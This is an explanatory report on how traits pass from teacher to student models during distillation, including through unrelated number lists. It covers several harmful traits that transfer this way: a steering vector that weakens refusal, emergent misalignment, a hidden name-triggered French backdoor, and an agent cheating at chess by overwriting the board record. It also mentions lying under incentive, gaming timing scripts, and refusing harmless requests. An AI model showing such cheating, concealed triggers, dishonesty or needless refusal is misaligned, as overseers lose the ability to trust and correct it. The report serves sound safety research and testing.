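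Preferences shifted toward the teacher more reliably. Developers often have a model choose the better of two answers, so the researchers tested their students on this task. After training on Llama's answers, Mixtral chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often and agreed with human judges 9.9 points less often. After training on Mixtral's answers, Llama chose answers from Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often and agreed with human judges 4.6 points more often. A developer who uses a student as a grader may therefore get one that favors its teacher's model family, although the student's own base model still influenced its choices more than the new data did.

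The same study shows that developers can select against a trait they can score. Training Llama on the least toxic of several models' answers to each prompt lowered its worst-case toxicity from 71.7 to 42.7, while training it on randomly chosen answers lowered it only to 70.5.

Later studies found that writing style passes on strongly but the removal of bias does not. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to tell two models apart by their responses. Fine-tuning a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen base model, each on a different teacher's answers, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

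*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) covers eight methods for stopping a model from relying on spurious correlations, clues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Students often relied on such clues more than their debiased teachers did, and they kept the most benefit from debiasing when they were similar in size to their teachers. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), text from an ordinary teacher tended to reduce students' social bias, while text from a misaligned teacher raised it. The effects were larger when both models came from the same family.

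### Passing on a weakened refusal

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a student picks up a flaw in its teacher's safety training when that flaw never shows in the teacher's answers to harmless questions. They created the flaw with a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They computed the vector by taking a model's average activations on harmful prompts and subtracting its average on harmless ones. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction makes the model refuse less, and a larger push weakens refusal more.

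The teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each answered 1,000 harmless prompts, once normally and once at each of five steering strengths. The researchers then fine-tuned unsteered copies of the same model on each set of answers, using LoRA at rank 16. They gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test, and GPT-4.1 judged which responses were unsafe.

The share of the damage that reached the student is

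τ = (S_steered − S_control) / (T_steered − T_normal)

where S and T are the student's and teacher's percentages of unsafe responses, and the control student learned from the unsteered teacher. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. The weakest setting changed the teachers too little to give a reliable ratio, so the table omits it.

| Steering strength | None | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
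|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher, % unsafe | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama student, % unsafe | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama τ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen teacher, % unsafe | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen student, % unsafe | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen τ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, whereas Qwen students steadily became less safe. Konig and colleagues think Llama's original safety training resists the change up to a point, but they didn't test this.

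They call the effect subliminal because none of the prompts asked for anything harmful. But the answers were ordinary, on-topic replies, and steering may have changed visible habits, such as how often the teacher added a warning or declined part of a request. Students could have learned those habits by imitation. The study also lacks a control in which the teacher is steered in a random direction, so some of the damage may come from training on text disrupted by steering in any direction. This concern is greatest for Llama at the strongest setting, where 19 percent of the teacher's outputs were degenerate. Qwen's teacher had no such failures, so its result is more convincing.

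The teacher and student were always the same underlying model, so the figures may not apply to a developer who trains on another company's answers. They do show that a developer has to test the student on harmful requests as well as check the training data for harmful content.

### How much of Gemini's safety behavior comes from SFT

Konig and colleagues damaged their teacher models on purpose, whereas Google DeepMind studied normal production models in the June 2026 comparison behind its claim about Gemini's safety properties. Its researchers applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

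The evaluations covered several kinds of behavior:

- ODCV, a benchmark of whether an AI agent breaks constraints in pursuit of a goal
- single-prompt dilemmas, scored for misaligned choices and for signs that the model knew it was being tested
- harmful requests the model answered, and harmless ones it refused because they looked harmful
- a coding task in which the model could cheat on a timing script instead of writing a faster algorithm
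- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with other models checking the responses for unwanted behaviors

The researchers describe the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" across these tests. They are cautious about other model families and note that the result may change in future versions of Gemini.

One reader objected that the result may show only that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is weak, and that a company with stronger training at that stage could see a large difference. The reader added that the dilemmas might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Both points are fair, and the comparison can't resolve them because it includes no model whose later safety training is known to work well. Another reader asked how the pretrained models score without any SFT. That matters because the comparison doesn't separate the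 effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

If another model (the teacher) wrote some of the SFT answers, it may have had reinforcement learning of its own, and its answers would carry the effects into the new model through SFT. Separating the teacher's influence from that of the prompts requires swapping the teacher, as Google DeepMind did in other experiments.

### Models that give another company's name

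Some models name a competitor's model when users ask who they are. Users of Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, reported that it appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed public training data that contained OpenAI links. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found such mistakes in 7 of 27 models. Because the confused models' outputs differed statistically from those of other models, the researchers concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. That difference is evidence that a company didn't merely rebrand someone else's model, but it is much weaker evidence that the company didn't train its own model partly on another's answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) instead treats wrong names, elicited with adversarial prompts, as a sign of distillation.

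The largest survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026), covers 190 models and eight languages and uses no system prompt that could supply a name. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. Olmo's Instruct models named ChatGPT with similar consistency, and Olmo 3 Instruct did train on answers from GPT-4.1. Some errors depended on language, such as those of Claude Opus 4.8, which misnamed itself only in Chinese.

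A model may call itself ChatGPT because it was distilled from ChatGPT's answers, or because its base model was trained on many web pages where an AI assistant introduces itself by that name. A reader commenting on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026), an earlier survey of 102 models, noted that some older models call themselves Siri or Alexa when their fine-tuning data gives them no name. Distillation is not a plausible explanation for those names.

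Zhong (2026), in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, found that the two explanations can work together. Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday prompts from people and from six models, removed every example that mentioned a model or AI company, and fine-tuned open models on each set. The Olmo 3 32B base model claimed to be Claude in 2.8 percent of responses to identity questions after training on human answers, and in 52.8 percent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Zhong's explanation is that the base model had already learned from the web to associate Claude's writing style with its name, so training it to write in that style also made it more likely to use the name.

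Two other results show that web text also influences the name a model gives itself. Olmo's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, and training on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little effect on that name. Training on human answers alone raised claims to be a GPT model from 25.6 to 45.5 percent. So a model that calls itself ChatGPT may never have trained directly on ChatGPT's answers. Training on human answers did not increase claims to be Claude, so those are harder to explain this way, at least for this base model.

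Zhong then had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three students, which suggests that students pick up the identity from the writing style. A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026), suggests that imitating a model's style is not enough to pass on its identity. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers while imitating one another. Across 36 training runs, the students' writing moved 10.6 points toward the imitated model on a classifier's scale, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points. Their claims to be the actual writer were still 17.7 points higher than after training on human answers. Some cue from the real writer must have survived the imitation, but nobody has identified it. The caveman rewriting may have removed that cue along with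 the obvious style. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, though the follow-up used three for its clearest case.

A model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence that it shares Claude's values. One Qwen model called itself Claude in 40 percent of responses after Zhong's training, yet it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude hedged every time. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) reports a similar gap in Kimi K3, which gave its name as Claude in 4 of 10 trials on July 17. In scenarios that rewarded lying, K3 lied about 1 percent of the time, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 was just as honest. Sonnet scored 88 percent, K3 11 percent and GPT-5.2 zero on a habit that does distinguish Claude, prefacing answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you".

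By July 20, K3's outputs no longer identified it as Claude, probably because Moonshot changed something on its servers. A developer can easily suppress a wrong name without changing anything else the model inherited. A consistent wrong name is a reason to investigate a model's training data, but it is weak evidence of distillation, and the absence of a consistent wrong name is even weaker evidence against it.

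### Inferring the teacher from the student's text

A better test would use the student's writing in general. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students, each on text from one of five teachers, and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing word choice or meaning did barely better than chance. Picking the teacher that assigned the student's text the highest probability also failed. In one case, Gemma assigned its own student's summaries a much lower probability than the other teachers did.

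Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced each text to its parts of speech and looked for common four-part patterns, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition ("a moving story about"). A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher about 50 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. On some tasks that was hardly better than counting short word sequences. The method also requires the true teacher to be among the candidates, and they note that extra fine-tuning or the use of several teachers could make identification harder.

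Resemblance between models is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier that had to assign Grok's responses to one of five other models chose ChatGPT 82.8 percent of the time. This could reflect distillation, shared web data or the lack of a closer match among the five. Models can also develop a recognizable style without learning from another model. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers could tell apart models trained from scratch even when they differed only in the order of their training data.

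Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, add the missing comparison: an earlier version of the suspected student, called the reference. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

gain = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average loss per token that the reference and the student have on those answers. The candidate with the largest gain is the likeliest teacher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on DeepSeek R1's answers fell from 1.0 to 0.7 between the two versions, and the loss on Llama's fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The student still finds Llama's text easier to predict, perhaps because it is simpler, but it has moved further toward R1.

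This method picked the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. When they used the student's loss alone, without the reference, the method failed for every student of two of the three teachers. The full method also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven public models known to have trained on R1's text. In a further test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace.

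The method has serious limits. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero, which is a problem because many closed models hide their reasoning. When the teacher had written under highly customized instructions, the method identified it for only half of the students. Deciding whether any candidate taught the student is harder than choosing among the candidates, because it requires a threshold. Accuracy was 83 percent when the threshold came from other students of the same teachers, and 61 percent when the teachers were new to the method. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list in the tests with new teachers, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

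With QwQ-32B's preview version as the reference, the method ranks R1 first among the candidate teachers of QwQ-32B. R1 was released between the two versions, which is consistent with this result. Rawat and colleagues call the result preliminary because real models may have several teachers that also learned from one another. If the result is right, R1 is an indirect source for Olmo 3 Think, which learned most of its mathematics and code from QwQ-32B.

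The method gives an outsider more information than the finished model alone, provided the company has released an earlier version and the outsider can see the probabilities both versions assign to text. It can identify a likely source, but not which traits came from it.

### Traits to measure before and after training

A developer can find inherited traits more directly by running the same tests on the teacher, the student before and after training, and a control student. The control is trained on answers to the same prompts, written either by humans or by the control itself. Repeating the training at least once helps separate small effects from noise.

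| Trait | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Writing style | Length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and use of lists or bold text on neutral prompts |
| Preferences as a grader | How often the model prefers answers from the teacher's family, prefers the longer answer, and agrees with people |
| Social bias | Scores on stereotype tests such as StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, kept separate for each group |
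| Toxicity | The most toxic of 25 completions for each provocative prompt |
| Calibration | The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy |
| Refusal | The share of harmful requests answered and of harmless requests refused |
| Choices in dilemmas | The share of misaligned choices, and how often the model shows signs of knowing it is being tested |
| Cheating | The share of coding tasks in which the model games the check instead of solving the problem |
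| Lying under incentive | The share of false answers when the prompt promises a reward for one |
| Political stance | Repeated answers to contested questions, in several languages |
| Self-identification | The names given in response to varied questions, in several languages and without a system prompt |
| Behavior with real users | The frequency of unwanted behaviors in responses to a sample of user prompts, with people checking the cases a judge model flags |

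## Testing whether unrelated data carries a trait

When a student learns from ordinary answers, it may pick up a trait from visible signs of it, such as a missing warning or a slanted recommendation. To rule this out, researchers need training data in which the trait cannot appear. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* under a new title in 2026), which named the effect, used lists of numbers. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favorite animal much more often.

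### The number-sequence experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Give the teacher a trait, usually through a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message). A typical one begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Fine-tuning the teacher to have the trait also works.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers. Given "Continue this sequence: 145, 267, 389", it might write "412, 533, 654".
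3. Delete every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the cat.

These examples come from Nief and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on open-weight models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data in the original study. Cloud and colleagues then cut the remainder to 10,000 examples so that every student trained on the same amount. It is worth checking how much data survives the filter before training a student, because the filter removed about 98 percent of the answers from two of the eight teachers that Vo and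 colleagues fine-tuned to prefer owls.

Cloud and colleagues tested their student models with 50 differently worded questions about animals. Students trained on the owl teacher's numbers chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to the summary of the result in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

### Ruling out other explanations

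Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favorite animal, so the experiment needs a control student trained on the answers of a neutral teacher, which is the same model without the instruction. When Gisler and colleagues used rewritten sentences instead of numbers, training on a neutral teacher's text raised the share of the student's answers naming the eagle from 13.6 to 18.9 percent. That was about a third of the rise they saw with a teacher instructed to love eagles.

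The numbers might also contain a code that any model could pick up. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1, and the Qwen model did not acquire the preference for owls. But a failure like this is weak evidence unless the student could have acquired the trait some other way. Dubiński and colleagues checked this in their own experiment. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model on its answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron counted correctly 9.8 percent of the time before this training and 9.5 percent after. Training it directly on letter counting raised this to 80.9 percent, so Nemotron could learn the task but did not learn it from Qwen's other answers.

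The signal therefore seems to depend on what the teacher and student have in common. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the signal to a shift in the teacher's internal activations that the student learns to reproduce. Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences did pass between different base models. But that experiment used ordinary answers, and associations with the trait survived the filtering.

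Results also vary a lot from run to run by chance. One random seed determines which numbers the teacher writes, and another determines how the student's training begins and the order of the examples. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation comes from the teacher's numbers, so repeating the training on a single dataset makes a result look more certain than it is.

### Results on an open model

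In their main setup, Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. Each student trained on 10,000 valid examples. The researchers then asked it 50 questions, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. They repeated this with six datasets per animal. With LoRA at rank 8, the setting from the original study, the averages were:

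| Animal | Original Qwen model, % of answers | Student, % of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 10.9 |

The cat result is large, but the owl gained about 10 points, compared with 48 in the original study. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect less reliable in the open model than in OpenAI's, with only a few animals showing it. Nief and colleagues got some of the other animal preferences to transfer by changing the rank, but they saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 at any rank they tried. The baseline in this table is the original model rather than a control student, so the table doesn't show how much of each change came simply from training on numbers.

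Counting names is a crude measure. Students of a wolf-loving teacher often gave "wolverine" as their favorite, and students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often liked bees, but the count includes neither answer. The method is dependable for plain mentions of an owl. Vo and colleagues had a person check 340 answers that a keyword search had sorted, and the person agreed with every classification.

### The September 2026 reproduction

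OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which the original study used for its main experiments, is no longer available, so outside checks have to rely on open-weight models. The most direct check is by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They reran the original code on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, added Mistral's Ministral 8B, and compared every student with a control student. The project took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or roughly half an hour per run.

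The original pattern held in Qwen. Some animals gained slightly more than in the original study, but students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. Each animal had five training runs, but all five used the same set of numbers, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between sets of numbers, which Nief and colleagues found to be the larger source of variation. A modest result for a single animal could easily change with new numbers.

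Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried actors and politicians. Politicians showed a significantly larger effect than animals did. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, Qwen mentioned Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student. The researchers report most results as log-odds ratios,

log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

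where p₁ is the student's rate of naming the target and p₀ is the control student's. For Trump this comes to about 8.6. The measure is useful for comparing targets with different starting rates, but it can make a tiny change look important. The rise for cats in the table above has a log-odds ratio of about 1.8, and so would a rise from 0.06 to 0.36 percent, which no user would notice.

Some of the students also changed in ways unrelated to which animal they preferred. Qwen gave a clean one-animal answer about 99 percent of the time before training, but only about 50 percent of the time after training on numbers from a teacher with the trait. The judge model put most of the remaining answers in a category for off-format answers and answers that expressed the trait in unexpected ways. Qwen had refused 20 to 25 percent of the questions about politicians, and its students refused fewer. A student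 can therefore become less cautious about a subject as well as gain a favorite, although a drop in refusals could account for only a small part of the result for Trump.

The reproduction also used chess moves in place of numbers. The teacher continued real opening lines with up to ten further moves in standard notation, and the filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal. Preferences still passed, though generally less strongly than through numbers, and the difference between chess and numbers was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma. The moves were often illegal, and this noise may partly explain the weaker effect.

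The researchers had teachers write numbers of one, two or three digits to test whether the range of possible answers matters. The effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, for every animal except the panda. They had expected single digits to carry less of the trait, because a teacher choosing among ten numbers can vary its answers less than one choosing among a thousand. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal, but they did not test this. The result means that restricting a teacher to very short or simple outputs is not a safe way for developers to block a trait.

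A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both datasets had frequency peaks at the same numbers, such as 123 and 678. The researchers infer that no specific number produces the preference, which is plausible. But students did learn something from such data, so the two datasets must differ in some way that this classifier missed.

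Ministral showed almost no effect for any category, whether through numbers or chess. Van der Weijden and colleagues suspect that the cause is its earlier training, its prompt format or the way fine-tuning proceeds, and they call for work on what makes it different. But they used the same fine-tuning settings for all three models, and the right settings vary even between animals within Qwen, so Ministral may be resistant or may just need different settings.

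### Misalignment, code and reasoning traces

Cloud and colleagues also tested a trait that matters for safety, unlike a love of owls. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it endorse harmful views on many other subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had misaligned teachers generate numbers, and students trained on those numbers became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, copied that precaution in a small experiment with GPT-2, banning numbers such as 666 and 911.

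The original study also reported that traits pass through code and chains of reasoning on mathematics problems. The strength of the effect varied by trait, and it was strongest with numbers. Code and mathematical reasoning are closer to the data developers use in practice, as in the training of Olmo 3 Think. But the effect usually depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and that model's two main teachers have different base models from Olmo.

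An open-model test of misalignment comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice. These teachers then answered harmless questions on many topics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any answers that it judged misaligned. In a separate run, the teachers solved mathematics problems instead. The students were copies of the original Llama. The figures below are averages over four teachers:

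| Model | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 6.7 |
| Student trained on mathematics solutions | 25.6 |
| Student trained on filtered answers to harmless questions | 57.6 |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3 |

The 57.6 percent figure is hard to interpret because the harmless answers of a teacher that gives bad advice may still carry a slight slant that the filter misses. Mathematics solutions have much less room for such a slant, yet students trained on them still gave misaligned answers almost four times as often as the original model. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safety training, which might explain part of the rise. But Askin and colleagues also trained misaligned students on an aligned teacher's output, and the students became less misaligned with every data source tested, which general damage from fine-tuning would not cause.

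These students were Llama 3.1 models, the same family in which Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer of animal preferences. The two results don't contradict each other, because the teachers here got their trait from fine-tuning rather than a prompt, and the data was not lists of numbers. Together they show that a model can fail to pick up a favorite animal from numbers and still pick up a worse trait from other data. The same could be true of Ministral, which nobody has tested this way.

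### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

Almost any model can act as if it loves owls when a prompt tells it to. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, asked whether unrelated data can also carry traits that are harder to produce. All of the teachers and students in their main tests were Qwen models, and each student started from the same model as its teacher:

| Trait | Data the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
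|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate letter counting | 11,000 answers to general instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a control student |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% on prompts with a male name or no name |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 lists of numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% for control students |

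The French example is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The students never saw a name or a word of French during this training, yet they learned both the behavior and its trigger. They also responded to female names that the teacher had not trained on. The result ranged from 15 to 39 percent across three students.

Of the three tests, the chess test is the closest to misconduct that would worry a developer. The model plays as an agent against a chess engine and can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher that cheats, then had it write numbers. Students trained on the numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games and won 43.2 percent, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent.

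Dubiński and colleagues also ran a control that the study by Konig and colleagues lacked. They steered some teachers with random vectors of equal strength, and the students of those teachers cheated no more than the original model did. The disruption that any steering causes to a teacher's text therefore doesn't explain the cheating.

Most of these results required training the student on more than the teacher's text. The French and chess students in the table learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position. With text alone, the French backdoor required 4.5 million lists of numbers, 50 times as many as with the probabilities. That student answered in French on at most 17 percent of the trigger prompts during training, and on 8.5 percent by the end. On a still harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained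 on text alone learned the format of the answers but none of the skill.

Letter counting did pass through text alone, perhaps because the original model could already do it 27 percent of the time. So a developer who trains only on written answers should worry more about strengthening a tendency the student already has than about adding a new one. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities, usually one distilling its own model, has more reason to worry about both.

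### Faithful paraphrases of hostile sentences

Gisler and colleagues moved the experiment into ordinary language and controlled the text's meaning. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write sentences, then instructed the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love an animal and paraphrase each sentence without changing its meaning. One set of sentences covered subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. Another set criticized the animal the teacher was told to love, as in "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures."

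GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. In the unrelated set they also deleted any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal, including "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins. The students, also GPT-4.1 nano, each trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then answered the 50 animal questions 200 times each. These are the percentages of answers that named the animal:

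| Animal and sentences | Original model | Student of neutral teacher | Student of teacher that loves the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Dolphin, disparaging | 31.8 | 34.4 | 52.5 |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| Eagle, disparaging | 14.0 | 13.5 | 26.3 |

Training on ten thousand faithful restatements of why dolphins are horrible made the student about 18 points fonder of dolphins than the control student. Sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes had almost the same effect. The control students were trained on equally hostile sentences about dolphins, worded by a neutral teacher, and showed no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

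The teacher occasionally softened the insults, which could undermine the result. For example, it turned a sentence in favor of moving money away from dolphins into one in favor of spending more on them. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers had a second model rescore a sample, and they read the paraphrases it rejected. They found seven softened or reversed sentences for dolphins (0.3 percent of the accepted paraphrases) and two for eagles (0.1 percent). At that rate, about 30 of the 10,000 dolphin paraphrases would have been softened or reversed. Thirty sentences seem unlikely to outweigh the rest, but both judges could have missed subtler differences in tone, and no one checked the full set by hand.

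The effect was also weak or absent for several animals. Elephants and wolves gained less than 3 points over the control. Owls gained 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant, although they had gained 48 in the number experiment. An earlier version of the experiment showed no effect for dogs or flies. The researchers tested hostile sentences only for dolphins and eagles, which had already shown a strong effect. Their confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between training runs.

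In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher with the trait does the paraphrasing, so its choice of words reaches the student directly. A possible defense instead uses a second model, without the trait, to paraphrase data that a suspect teacher has already written. The student then sees the second model's words, and much less of the original wording may remain. Zhong's "caveman" experiment worked this way, and it removed nearly all of Claude's identity from two of three students.

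The neutral teacher here does not test that defense either, because it paraphrased sentences from Claude, which had no instruction to love dolphins. The result is more relevant to developers who have a model rephrase existing documents to make new training text. The rephrasing model is a teacher too, even if developers regard the original text as the source, and checking that it preserved the documents' meaning would not reveal any traits it passed on.

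### Effects on images

Training on numbers can even affect how a model handles images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts both text and images. They trained students on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers from teachers with a favorite animal, color, pattern, art style or object. The students saw no images during this training. It changed the language model that processes encoded images but not the part of the model that encodes them.

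To measure the effect on a cat student, the researchers first averaged the original model's activations over photographs of cats and over photographs of other animals. The difference, d, is a direction that points toward cats. They then showed the original model and the student unrelated images, such as clouds, and computed

shift = ⟨h_S − h_O, d⟩ / |d|²

where h_S and h_O are the average activations of the student and the original model on those images. A shift of 1 would mean that clouds had moved toward cats by the full distance between other animals and cats.

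Of 56 students, 53 shifted toward their teacher's trait. The average shift was about 5 percent for animals and colors, 9 percent for art styles and 24 percent for patterns. Students of a neutral teacher showed almost no shift. With 10,000 lists instead of 100,000, the shift for animals and colors was under 1 percent, so the effect depends heavily on the amount of data. All 18 students in a second model family, Molmo2, also shifted toward their trait.

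These shifts inside the model are small, but some of them affected its output. The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same language model to process its prompts, so Amjith and colleagues could substitute a student for the original. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students with a favorite color or art style had almost no effect on the pictures, even though their internal shifts were at least as large as the animal students'.

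The researchers also trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate the trait. These students' image representations shifted toward the trait about as much as those of students whose teachers loved it. In text, students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favorite color in 3 percent of answers, compared with 65 percent for students of teachers that loved it. But for cats, the teacher's attitude made almost no difference. Asked what animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model.

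The standard animal test, which asks a student model for its favorite animal, can't show whether a student that names the cat more often has acquired a preference for cats or only a tendency to mention them. Training another student on numbers from a teacher that hates cats can distinguish the two, but most of the animal studies did not do this. The tests of misalignment and cheating are less prone to this problem because they score what the student does rather than which word it produces.

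## Explaining which traits pass through unrelated data

In Qwen, training a student on numbers from a cat-loving teacher makes it favor cats, but numbers from a dolphin-loving teacher don't make it favor dolphins. An explanation has to show why a trait can pass through data with no visible connection to it, and why only some traits do. A theorem partly answers the first question. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for language models, but all of them face serious objections.

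### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

The original subliminal-learning study included a proof for a teacher and student that start from the same weights, θ₀. Training then moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Each output of the network on a given input, such as the score for the token "7" after a list of numbers, has a slope g, which lists how fast that output rises with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by about g·Δ, the inner product of g and Δ (the sum of the products of their matching entries).

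An imitation step changes the student's weights to reduce half the squared gap between the two outputs. With step size η, the student moves by

η (g·Δ) g

and the inner product of that movement with Δ is

η (g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds for any input, including one unrelated to what the teacher learned. When the student matches many outputs at once, the inner product becomes a sum of such squares. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's sampled text has the same effect on average, because the samples are drawn from the teacher's probabilities.

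Suppose a network has only two weights and the teacher has moved by Δ = (0.1, 0). The output that the student imitates has slope (1, 2), so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher. With a step size of 0.5, the student moves by 0.5 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10). The inner product with Δ is 0.005, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student has also changed its second weight, which the teacher never touched, and that affects some traits:

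| Slope of the trait | Change in the teacher | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| (1, −1) | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The second trait rose in the teacher but fell in the student. A smaller step would move the student less far in the same direction, so the second trait would still fall.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a student acquires any particular trait of its teacher. A trait is certain not to fall only if its slope points along Δ, as it would if the teacher had taken one small training step on that trait alone. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the student will move. If g·Δ is zero for some input, the student learns nothing from imitating the teacher on that input.

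Longer training weakens the argument further. A real teacher takes many steps on many examples, so Δ is a sum of many updates and no longer points along the slope of one trait. The student also takes many steps. After the first one, its slopes have changed and its remaining difference from the teacher is no longer Δ.

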